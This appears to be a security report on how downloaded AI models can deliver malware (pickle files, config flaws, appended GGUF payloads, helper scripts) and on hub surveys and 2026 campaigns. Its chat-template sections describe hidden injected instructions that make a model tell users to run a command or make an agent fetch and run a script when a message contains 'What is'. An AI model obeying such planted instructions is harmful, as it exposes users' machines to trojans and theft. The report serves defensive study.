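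A downloaded model can run the uploader's code on the user's computer in several ways. The user may run a script that came with the model. The loading library may import Python files from the model's folder, or a configuration setting may direct it to code stored elsewhere. The weights may be in a pickle file, which can run code when opened. The chat template is also a small script, though it can do much less than the other kinds of code.

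### Helper scripts

The simplest method is to include a script with the weights and instruct users to run it, perhaps as a setup step. This works with any weight format and doesn't require a flaw in any library. Once started, the script can do anything the user can do on that computer.

A script included with a model runs only if the user runs it, so the user can avoid the danger by loading the model with software from elsewhere. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* argues that any reasonably cautious engineer would think twice before running such a file, but a campaign on Hugging Face in spring 2026 relied on people doing so. The presence of a script is also a poor warning sign. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) notes that model folders often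 contain auxiliary scripts and leftover files that play no part in loading.

### Python code that comes with a model

Some models legitimately need their own code. A configuration file is enough to describe a model made of standard parts, but someone who invents a new part, such as a new way to encode word order, also has to publish the Python code for it. Siddiq and colleagues point out that otherwise every user would have to rebuild that part by hand.

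Transformers runs code from a model's repository only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. It is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* recommends turning it on only for repositories the user trusts and whose code they have read. Once the setting is on, the model's code runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

Harm therefore requires both malicious code in the folder and the user's permission to run it. But giving permission can become routine. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate the setting with DeepSeek-R1, a well-known model whose official page includes Python code of this kind. People who have turned the setting on for an original model have little reason to hesitate before doing the same for a copy.

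In the first of their three threat scenarios, an attacker downloads a harmless model, changes its code and uploads the copy as an improved version, which closely resembles how cracks are repackaged. In the second, the attacker hijacks a trusted account, so even the publisher's own page is unsafe. In the third, someone alters the files on their way to the user, for instance on a mirror or in a local cache.

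Leaving the setting off is meant to stop code from running this way. Users who need the code can tie their program to one specific revision of the model so that the uploader cannot change the code later, but this only helps if they have checked that revision.

The safeguard has also had bugs. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which could save a Python file from a model's page before checking whether the user had agreed to it. The library still refused to run the file without permission. More serious flaws affected Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three through which a malicious model could run code on any machine that loaded it.

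### CVE-2026-4372: code execution through a configuration file

A configuration file is plain text and contains no program. It can do harm only if the software that reads it turns a setting into an action. Transformers had a flaw that allowed this, listed as CVE-2026-4372 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Pluto Security found the flaw and disclosed it in June 2026.

In March 2025, the Transformers library gained the ability to download kernels, small packages of code that speed up a model's calculations. An internal setting determined which kernel the library used. When the library loaded a model, it copied every setting from the downloaded configuration file, including internal ones that outsiders were not supposed to control. An attacker could therefore name their own package in that file, and the library would download and run it. Turning off trust_remote_code did not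 prevent this, because that check covered Python files in the model's folder but not kernels. The user only had to load the model, and saw no warning.

Pluto Security found the flaw in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that had an optional package for kernels. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because the company traced the flaw to a change introduced in version 4.56.0 in August 2025.

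Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security first reported the problem. The library now ignores the internal setting when it appears in a downloaded configuration. It also blocks kernels from outside an official collection unless the user has turned on trust_remote_code. The second change is more robust because it would still apply if someone found another way to insert a kernel's name.

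Few users could have known that the update was urgent. The release notes briefly mentioned a security vulnerability in a list of routine fixes, and the catalogue entry followed 81 days later. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported the details on 4 June. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly installations.

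The figure that drew most attention, 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, greatly overstates the danger. The optional package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, so most of those copies of Transformers were probably not open to this attack. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on machines with powerful graphics processors, which tend to hold the most valuable passwords and data. That is a fair point about who was exposed, but it does not increase the number of exposed copies. Pluto Security proposed a severity of 9.6 out of 10, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8. Pluto Security's evidence that the attack works comes from its own demonstration, not from an attack on real users.

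### Pickle files

Pickle is a Python format for saving objects and restoring them later. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, some of these instructions import a function and others call it. A file can import functions that run any text as code, so whoever writes the file can make it run whatever code they choose. The remaining instructions can then restore the weights as usual. In Hugging Face's harmless demonstration, the file printed a message and then returned the original data, so the victim of a real attack would have a working model and no reason to suspect anything.

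Opening a malicious pickle file is enough to cause harm if the program that opens it carries out all of its instructions. PyTorch, the software framework whose checkpoints made pickle so common, now restricts which instructions its loader will carry out. Since version 2.6, the loader has defaulted to a mode called weights_only, which permits only the functions needed to rebuild ordinary weights and a few basic types of data, and forbids imports while the file is opening.

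The restricted mode has failed at least twice. An advisory from April 2025, cert.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, describes a way to run code despite it in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. Another, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), describes malicious checkpoints that could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.10.0. The manual page for the loader, PyTorch's *torch.load*, still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

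Users can also turn the restriction off, and sometimes have to, because some older checkpoints contain a whole model object and not just its weights. When the default changed, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned in *BC-Breaking Change* that these checkpoints would no longer load, and told people to disable the restricted mode for them. This advice is reasonable for a file the user made, but following it for a stranger's file brings back the original danger, and the user is likely to see it as a fix for an annoying error.

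A better solution is to convert the weights to a format that cannot hold instructions, but whoever does this must first open the pickle file and risk running any code in it. Conversion tools can also have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one in Transformers that let a malicious checkpoint run code when a user converted it.

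A volunteer who converts a model from pickle to safetensors copies only the numbers, leaving any malicious instructions in the old file. A third-party upload can therefore be safer than the original, at least against the risk that the file runs malicious code. This differs from cracked software, where repackagers may add malware but seldom remove any.

### Safetensors, GGUF and leftover bytes

A safetensors file has a header and a block of numbers. The header gives each tensor's (table of weights) name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the file. The header may also hold free text. Nothing in the file makes the loader call a function, so it can't run code the way a pickle can. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on its hub. But Transformers loads safetensors only where the uploader has supplied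 it, so a folder that contains only a pickle still exposes the user to the risks of a pickle.

According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the tensors listed in the format's header must also account for every byte of the data. This prevents polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once, such as a set of weights that another program would open as an archive.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that early versions of the safetensors library did not compare the header with the size of the data, so anyone could attach extra material to the end of a file. The auditors reported ten problems and rated none of them high-severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that the missing check has since been added and that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. EleutherAI, a research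 group, commissioned the audit with Hugging Face and Stability AI. All three wanted to adopt the format, but they published the full report, including its criticisms.

GGUF is more permissive. Its specification, reproduced in Debian's *gguf.md*, aims to let developers add new kinds of information without breaking older software. A table in the file lists the location of each tensor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that LM Studio and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, read only those locations. An attacker can therefore add a program after the last tensor without changing how the model behaves or triggering a warning from the software.

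The attached program does nothing by itself, because a computer runs bytes only when some software treats them as instructions, and llama.cpp never reads these. The program can do harm only if something else finds it in the file, copies it out and starts it. That could be a helper script, a command that the user pastes into a terminal, or malware already on the machine. Attaching the program to a model helps the attacker hide it, since it arrives inside a file of several gigabytes that the user wanted anyway, and the command that starts it does not have to download anything suspicious.

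Safetensors refuses files with leftover bytes, which removes the easiest hiding place for malware but not every one. Düzgün mentions *EvilModel*, a 2021 laboratory study that hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. A loader reads those digits as ordinary numbers. Like malware in leftover bytes, malware hidden there is inert and needs another program to extract it.

### Chat templates

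Chat templates are written in Jinja, a language for assembling text. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains that they arrange the conversation, descriptions of the tools a model can use, and the results of those tools. Models in formats other than GGUF usually have the template in a separate file, so choosing safetensors does not protect against a malicious template.

This script runs every time the user sends a message, without asking permission, but it has little power over the computer. According to Düzgün, programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, run templates in a restricted environment with no connection to Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system do not work. In a program that runs templates in Python, safety depends on how well the developers have confined the template.

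A template can, however, change what the model reads. It can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, such as telling the model to begin each answer with a command for the user to run. It can also include instructions that take effect only when a certain phrase appears, such as telling an agent (a model with permission to use other software) to download something. Düzgün found uploads of both kinds on Hugging Face in November 2026.

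For the attack to work, the model has to follow the hidden instructions, and then either the user has to run the suggested command or an agent has to have permission to run it. A user who only chats with the model and never copies a command from it is fairly safe. If the user lets an agent run commands without approval, the attack may succeed without any further mistake on the user's part.

A malicious template has an effect similar to that of a weight backdoor, but it is much easier to find and remove. A template is readable text, so anyone can compare it with the original developer's version. Replacing it fixes the problem without changing the weights.

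### Which routes apply to adapters

An adapter is much smaller than a full model, but its weights come in the same file formats. Loading an adapter saved as a pickle can run code, which the safetensors format prevents. An uploader can also include a helper script with an adapter, as with a full model.

The remaining routes depend mostly on the base model, which normally supplies the configuration, the template and any special code. Someone who gets the base model from its maker and adds a stranger's safetensors adapter is therefore exposed to very little of the stranger's code. The exposure increases if the adapter's folder contains its own template, which the program may use. It also increases if the program automatically downloads whatever base model the adapter specifies, because the user must then also trust the account that published that model.

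| Route | What the user does besides loading the model | What closes it | Can an adapter bring it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper script | Starts the script | Using other software to load the model | Yes |
| Python code with the model | Turns on trust_remote_code | Leaving it off | Rarely, because the base model supplies the code |
| Configuration file | Nothing, if the library has a suitable flaw | Updating the library | Mainly through the base model |
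| Pickle | Nothing, if the loader is unrestricted | Safetensors, or an up-to-date restricted loader | Yes |
| Chat template | Runs a command, or lets an agent run it | Using the original developer's template | Only if it comes with a template |

### The objection that weights are not programs

The strongest objection to treating cracked software as a precedent is that weights are not programs. A keygen has to run to produce a key, so anyone who uses one gives a stranger's code access to their computer. Weights in a data-only format are numbers that the user's own software multiplies and adds. The resulting model may mislead people, but the numbers cannot steal a password. A careful person can therefore get the full benefit of a stranger's model without running the stranger's code.

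If this is right, songs and films, which seldom carry malware, are a better comparison than cracks.

Loading a model always involves more than reading its weights. Software also has to read the configuration, build the model, open the files and run the template, and a mistake in any of these steps can give an attacker control. Pluto Security compares its discovery with the PyTorch flaw of April 2025. In both cases, the file could run code even though people had chosen the setting that the developers described as safe. The company concludes that users should treat loading any model like running a program, and should do it in an isolated environment without passwords or unrestricted internet access.

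This advice is sensible but only partly answers the objection. A flaw in a library can be exploited only in certain versions, and the attack stops working when people update. CVE-2026-4372 also needed an optional package that most users of Transformers did not have. A distributor who earns a fee for each infected computer would rather have something that works on nearly all of them, as a keygen does. The helper script comes closest to that among the routes into a model user's computer, because it needs no flaw and no particular version. Pickle comes next, wherever people still open it without restrictions.

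The comparison with films is less reassuring than it seems. The film titles at the top of Kalafut and colleagues' malware count on Limewire brought up infected programs and archives, not infected films. A model with a malicious helper script works in much the same way, because the user downloads it for the weights but the script does the damage. The objection therefore holds for people who load data-only files with up-to-date software and ignore everything else in the folder, but not for people who follow the uploader's instructions, as users of cracks have always had to do.

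## Surveys of whole model hubs

Researchers who have searched Hugging Face for malicious models have found very few, between about 0.15 and 39 per 100,000. The range is wide because the teams looked for different attacks and defined "malicious" differently. Some published figures are far higher, such as a total of 51,700 models with problems, but those count models that could run code, whether or not the code is harmful.

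### Models that researchers judged malicious

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) reported the first large survey in *Models Are Codes*. They built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They examined 705,991 repositories (model folders on the hub), excluding those with restricted access, and found 91 malicious models, or 12.9 per 100,000 repositories. Nearly a fifth of the repositories contained no model files, and excluding them raises the rate to 15.9 per 100,000.

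Of the 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle. The other 15 used a feature of Keras, a machine-learning framework, that lets a model include its own code. Zhao and colleagues considered GGUF safe and did not look for malware in it, so their count cannot include malicious chat templates.

Some of the 91 were probably harmless. The team's breakdown has a category for proofs of concept, which researchers make to show that an attack is possible. One account uploaded ten of the models and labelled them as research, although they did connect to outside servers. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) re-examined 80 supposedly malicious models that an earlier team had collected, partly from MalHug's finds. They reclassified 21 as harmless, 18 of them because the code did little more than display a message. If the same share of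 MalHug's 91 were harmless, the rate would fall to about 9.5 per 100,000, though the two collections only partly overlap.

Zhao and colleagues also found that malicious uploads were most common in the first half of 2024, and suggested that attacks were escalating. But the hub was growing fast, and people had had more time to notice and remove older malicious uploads.

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed model files by loading them and recording what each one did to the computer. They successfully loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories updated in 2025, and confirmed by hand that 23 were malicious, or about 29 per 100,000. They had switched off protections such as PyTorch's restricted loading mode, so this rate measures how often files contain an attack, not how often they would harm a user with up-to-date software.

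The highest rate comes from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026). Ali and Case used a similar method on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, for a rate of 39 per 100,000 Hugging Face models. They single out two of the 41 as real-world malware, and counting only those two lowers the rate to 1.9 per 100,000.

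The same survey found no malicious models among 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site that also hosts models. At Hugging Face's overall rate, there should have been about 16, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning by ModelScope, so better policing is not an obvious explanation, at least there. Perhaps people who want to test or demonstrate an attack mostly choose the best-known hub. At the rate for real-world malware, 40,000 models should include fewer than one case, so the survey does not show that ModelScope or Kaggle is safer from criminals.

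### Models that could run code

Protect AI, which sells a model scanner called Guardian, has scanned Hugging Face in partnership with the hub since October 2024. *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models as of 1 April 2025. The four million in the title refers to versions, and a model gets a new version whenever its uploader changes it. The exact total was 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories. The share of models with a problem is therefore 1.2 per cent if each version counts separately, and 3.7 per cent if each repository counts once. The second figure is closer to what a user would understand by "models".

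Neither percentage is an infection rate, because Guardian flags any model that can run code of the uploader's choosing, "regardless of intent". Protect AI's reason for this rule is that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The rule is sensible for a bank deciding which files to let in, but it is little help in estimating how many uploaders are attackers. If malicious models were as common as in the MalHug survey, the 1.41 million repositories would contain about 180 of them, roughly one for every 280 models flagged.

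Many uses of a suspicious function can turn out to be harmless. In the MalHug study, Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr in model files. Hugging Face labels this Python function unsafe because an attacker could use it to reach dangerous functions. The researchers checked how the models used it and found no malicious case.

An earlier Protect AI post, *Taking Security at Face Value*, found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models could run code, or about 0.8 per cent. The later figure is higher, but Protect AI had by then expanded its scanner to cover more formats and kinds of problem, so the increase does not show that the hub became more dangerous.

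Siddiq and colleagues studied one possible route for malware on five platforms, the Python code that some models need in order to load. They counted a repository if it had the hub's tag for custom code or contained a Python file with a name commonly used for such code.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom loading code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) |
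| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) |

The percentages for the last two are not alarming in themselves, because both are small collections of models that depend on code by design. On Hugging Face, fewer than one model in fifty gives users a reason to turn on trust_remote_code.

The team then checked the code that would run during loading with several analysis tools. On Hugging Face, one tool found weaknesses in 7.7 per cent of the repositories with custom code, but 78 per cent of its warnings concerned "assert", a routine statement that programmers use to check their assumptions. YARA, a tool that looks for patterns typical of malware, found matches in 7 per cent, mostly to the signature of a 3D graphics file format. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that the matches were not clear evidence of malware. Four commonly used model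 scanners found nothing in this code, but they mainly inspect weights files and could easily miss a malicious script.

### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Malspark, the security project behind Düzgün's report on malicious GGUF files, ran the most complete survey, which also had the lowest rate. The scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), from the security news site ThreatRoundup, reports that the scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün looked for templates with hidden instructions and for GGUF files with extra bytes after the last tensor.

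The scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, which is a rate of 0.15 per 100,000 repositories. But most repositories on the hub have no GGUF files, so they could not have contained a trojan hidden in this way. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, which makes the rate 2.2 per 100,000 GGUF repositories. This rate is more useful to someone choosing a model to run in LM Studio or llama.cpp.

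Two accounts had uploaded the five models. Two of the models carried a Windows trojan, and three had templates meant to make an agent download and run a script. With so few uploaders, the rate could easily have been zero or several times higher; a third uploader with ten infected files, for example, would have tripled it.

The result also depends heavily on the date of the scan. The accounts published the models between 21 and 24 November, and Hugging Face had disabled all five by 28 November. A scan a week earlier or a few days later would have found none of them. If five such models appeared every week and each lasted a week, a scan on any day would find about five, but about 260 would appear in a year. Nobody has published repeated scans that would show whether that week was typical.

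Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, based on 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* ("Trojans in GGUF models on Hugging Face") that downloads are not people and that the number of infected computers is unknown. Düzgün acknowledges the first point in the article's text. The download count kept rising until the takedown, and Faisal reports a later total of 2,807.

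### Why the rates differ

| Survey | What it counted | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all repositories | Malicious templates or hidden programs | 0.15 |
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | The same five models | 2.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious pickle and Keras models, probably with some demonstrations | 13 |
| Digregorio and colleagues | PyTorch and Keras files that attacked the computer when loaded | 29 |
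| Ali and Case, Hugging Face only | Recent uploads that behaved maliciously when loaded or run | 39 |
| Protect AI, by repository | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 3,700 |

Much of the variation comes from what each survey divided by. Düzgün divided by every repository on the hub, including empty ones and those in formats the trojan could not use. Digregorio and colleagues divided by files in the two frameworks where they expected trouble. Counting only files in risky formats gives a higher rate than counting everything, even if both surveys find the same malicious models.

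The surveys also looked for different attacks. MalHug would have missed all five of Düzgün's models, and a search for malicious templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files would miss a malicious pickle. The five models are therefore a minimum for the hub on that day. Adding up the surveys' counts would not give a total, because the earliest and latest surveys are more than two years apart.

Surveys miss models that were removed before the scan. On 24 November, two days before the Malspark scan, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from a campaign to steal passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The scan could not include them, although they had been on the hub that week. A survey of recent uploads, such as Ali and Case's, can catch more of these short-lived files if the researchers download them soon after publication.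 This may partly explain that survey's higher rate.

Nearly everyone who publishes a count also has a scanner to promote. Protect AI pointed out that Hugging Face's own checks had missed 1,347 of the 3,354 models the company flagged, and ended by recommending its scanner, Guardian, to companies. A firm that sells a scanner benefits from a broad definition of "unsafe". The academic teams were also presenting new tools, which look better if they find things that others miss. Malspark's scanner is free, but its author still benefits from attention, which may explain the word "victims" in the headline. Siddiq and colleagues, who had no scanner to promote, reported no confirmed malware.

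The counts can be accurate despite these interests. Digregorio and colleagues checked every flagged file by hand, and their stricter definition reduced the number of models counted as malicious in an existing collection. The figures that nobody has checked file by file, which include the largest ones, need the most caution.

### Uncensored models as bait

The precedent of cracked software suggests that attackers will offer things that are normally paid for, withheld or forbidden. The Malspark scan appears to support this, since the uploaders had advertised all five models as uncensored. Stokel-Walker's figure of more than 6,500 uncensored models in July 2026 is only about 0.2 per cent of the number of repositories that Düzgün scanned in November.

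That percentage is too low for a fair comparison because it relies on three tags, "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic" (the name of a tool that removes refusals), which many uncensored models may lack. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and a language model to sort the results. It identified 12,182 uncensored models on Hugging Face by early March 2026, nearly twice the July count despite the earlier date.

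All five malicious models were GGUF files, so the best comparison is with other models in that format. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, equal to 3.6 per cent of the GGUF repositories in the November scan. This estimate is rough. Some of the copies were in other formats, which inflates it, but people were adding about a thousand uncensored models of all kinds a month in early 2026, so the estimate was probably too low by November.

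The five models are not independent evidence, because only two accounts chose the bait. If each uploader had picked a type of GGUF model at random, and 3.6 per cent were uncensored, both would have picked an uncensored one about once in 770 tries. If the true share were 10 per cent, it would happen once in 100. The uploaders therefore probably chose this bait on purpose, but two uploaders in one week are too few to show what attackers generally do.

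Other cases from the hub fit the expectation less well. The campaign that Hugging Face stopped on 24 November used a supposedly improved version of Llama 3.2, a free model. Protect AI found a likely malicious account called "facebook-llama", a name that suggested a link to Meta. People looking for those models wanted something from a reputable developer rather than something forbidden.

Malicious models were also rare among the uncensored ones, at five in 8,164, or about 0.06 per cent. Cornelißen rightly warns against treating the "uncensored" label as a sign of malware and advises looking at who altered the model. According to 10a Labs, three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and none of them uploaded any of the five malicious models that Düzgün reported.

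An unknown account can nevertheless blend in. One infected model's name began with "Huihui", like the releases of huihui-ai, a prolific maker of uncensored models. Other people had already repackaged that account's 192 original models about 1,800 times, so one more copy from a stranger would not have looked odd. Criminals who label their malware as a known group's crack also rely on people accepting copies from strangers.

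All five malicious models were third-party uploads, as one would expect from the precedent of cracked software. But the surveys' headline totals do not separate third-party uploads from publishers' releases, so we cannot tell from them which group has the higher rate of malicious models.

### Why these are not comparable with the P2P rates

The hub figure of 39 per 100,000 and the 68 per cent that Kalafut and colleagues measured on Limewire measure different things. The Limewire figure is a share of search responses, so it mostly reflects two widely shared pieces of malware. The hub figure counts each model once, however many times it has been downloaded.

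The share of distinct files on Limewire, 35.5 per cent, is a little closer to the hub figures, but it covers only programs, archives and Office documents. The hub surveys mostly counted weights, which are more like the songs and films that Kalafut and colleagues left out. They used general antivirus software, whereas each hub survey tested for particular kinds of attack through a model. Limewire also had no owner who could delete an infected file for everyone.

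These differences make it impossible to calculate how many times safer a hub is, but they probably do not explain the whole gap, since even the highest hub rate for malicious models is below 0.04 per cent. Someone who picked a model at random from Hugging Face would be very unlikely to get malware, but users do not pick at random, so a rate per download would describe their risk better. To calculate it, researchers would need the number of downloads of all malicious models, including removed ones, and the hub's total downloads over the same period.

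### Channels without a count

None of these studies surveyed torrents, independent mirrors or chat groups for malicious models. 10a Labs found 110 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram, but it counted applications, not infected files. Torrents, mirrors and chat groups would be harder to survey than Hugging Face, which lists all its public content. Researchers would have to search for models by name, as the P2P teams did for programs, and their results would depend on the names they chose.

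Copies also move between hubs. In 2024, OpenCSG introduced a feature for copying repositories from other sites in bulk, and Siddiq and colleagues link it to a jump of 3,863 new repositories with custom code in a single month. After Hugging Face disabled Düzgün's five models, Cornelißen found that Ollama, a service for downloading and running models, still offered a file identical to one of them. The file's page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen checked for only one known file, so the finding gives no infection rate for Ollama, but it shows that a model can remain available elsewhere after it is no longer counted on Hugging Face.

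## Case reports of malicious models on hubs

Surveys count the malicious models that a scanner found at one point in time, but contain little about who uploaded them or whom they were targeting. Reports on individual campaigns contain more of that detail. Most of the well-documented campaigns date from 2026, and the reports usually come from the security companies that found them.

### Early finds

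In 2024, JFrog, which sells software security tools, found more than 100 models on Hugging Face that could run code on a user's computer. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) recounts this find and one by ReversingLabs, which became public in 2025 under the name nullifAI. The models ReversingLabs found opened a reverse shell, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker send commands back.

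The Next Web concluded that the problem had grown since then, citing the 51,700 models that Protect AI had flagged. But that total, like JFrog's, counts models that could run code, not attackers.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed copy of Qwen2, a free Chinese model, uploaded to Hugging Face in March 2026. It contained no weights. The main file was 10 kilobytes, whereas a real model with the stated dimensions would need about 300 megabytes. Opening the file started a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The uploader changed the repository repeatedly over two days, apparently to get the malware working. Hugging Face removed it after the report, three days after the upload. By then it had 108 downloads.

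The report treats this as an attack, but it could also have been an experiment. The uploader's organisation was called LQCTestingSpace, and nobody has identified a victim or shown what the uploader wanted to do with the access.

### The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026

The next case is much less doubtful. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS was offering a copy on Hugging Face. On 7 May, HiddenLayer, a company that protects AI systems, found the copy among the site's most popular models. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), explains how the copy worked.

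The fake page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's own documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole folder and start a script. The script first displayed made-up training results to look like an ordinary loading program. It then fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site, which let the operator change the malware without editing the repository.

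On Windows, the last stage was an infostealer, which also took screenshots and Discord data. On Macs and Linux, the script failed without an error message.

Hugging Face's counters showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and the model rose to the top of the site's trending list. That is an average of nearly four downloads a second for a tool with a narrow purpose. HiddenLayer then found that all but ten of the accounts behind the likes had names that followed one of two patterns: 504 consisted of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits.

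HiddenLayer concluded that the operator had almost certainly inflated both the like and download counts. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because anyone can see who liked the model but not who downloaded it. Some of the downloads were probably real, especially once the model was at the top of the list, but nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many.

Some of the suspicious accounts behind the fake likes also followed anthfu, an account that had uploaded six more malicious repositories on 24 April. These contained a nearly identical script that fetched its instructions from the same address. Five had "GGUF" in their names, as ordinary conversions of models for personal computers do. One of those five promised an uncensored model, and another promised a model "distilled" from Claude Opus, supposedly trained on the output of Anthropic's paid model. The sixth was named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro.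 The operator had therefore been trying different kinds of bait on the hub for almost two weeks before HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter.

Hugging Face had removed the fake by 8 May. HiddenLayer found that the server delivering the infostealer had earlier delivered malware connected to an attack on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The company thinks the campaigns may be linked. If they are, the people behind the fake had no special interest in AI and used Hugging Face as one more site that accepts uploads from strangers.

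### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted server owners. Pluto Security traced it to 31 malicious repositories and seven Hugging Face accounts. Antipov (2026) summarises the findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 but ran a crypto farm. Mass substitution found on Hugging Face").

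The attacker used a set of small Qwen2 models for testing as bait, to target people who ran models on servers with graphics cards through Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for making models available to other software. If a user had allowed the model's own code to run, the malware started before any model loaded. The most downloaded fake contained no model at all. It installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process. The miner restarted if someone stopped it and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

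Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the connected accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later version could escape its container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the whole machine. By the time Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but another account still offered a copy.

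In their survey, Ali and Case found no malicious models among spring uploads to ModelScope, but the accounts there show that at least one criminal was using the site by autumn.

This campaign also provides the best evidence of what such an attack earns. The fakes had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for a single model. According to Antipov, Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. That is roughly 16 cents per download, and the total is far less than the $4.67 million that CloudSEK attributed to one network of crack sites. The comparison is loose because the attacker may have had other wallets and could have sold access through the reverse shells.

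Pluto Security's researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

### The two GGUF campaigns of November 2026

The two accounts behind the uncensored models in the Malspark scan attacked in different ways.

The first account, Mir2k, was new. On 22 November its owner created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty. Cornelißen notes that their names referred to models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The owner was probably reserving the names so that people would find these pages as soon as the real models came out.

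The other two repositories eventually held working models with a Windows trojan appended to the file. Their chat templates were clean at first. According to Faisal, the owner replaced both templates on 26 November and again about nine hours later. From then on, the templates instructed the models to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it.

Because of this delay, anyone who had checked the template when the model first appeared would have found nothing wrong. The delay also protected people who downloaded the files before 26 November, because they received the trojan without the instruction to start it. The two models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, and an unknown but possibly large share of those came before the instruction was added.

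The trojan stole browser passwords, looked for two popular cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes, and could watch through the webcam. It mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. Cornelißen adds that it could not read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption, and that trying to stop it would crash Windows.

The second account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November, under names advertising an uncensored model for cybersecurity work. The copies were downloaded 482 times in total. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Many ordinary questions begin with those words, so an agent could have triggered the attack within minutes of starting work.

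The script was on a hacked WordPress website, according to ThreatRoundup. Düzgün could not obtain it, so nobody has established what it did. He found no earlier public report of criminals combining a program hidden in a GGUF file with a template that they switched on later, although researchers had demonstrated similar hidden instructions in 2025.

Hugging Face disabled all five models within about a day of Malspark's report, after they had been online for four to seven days.

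### Malware uploaded by an AI agent

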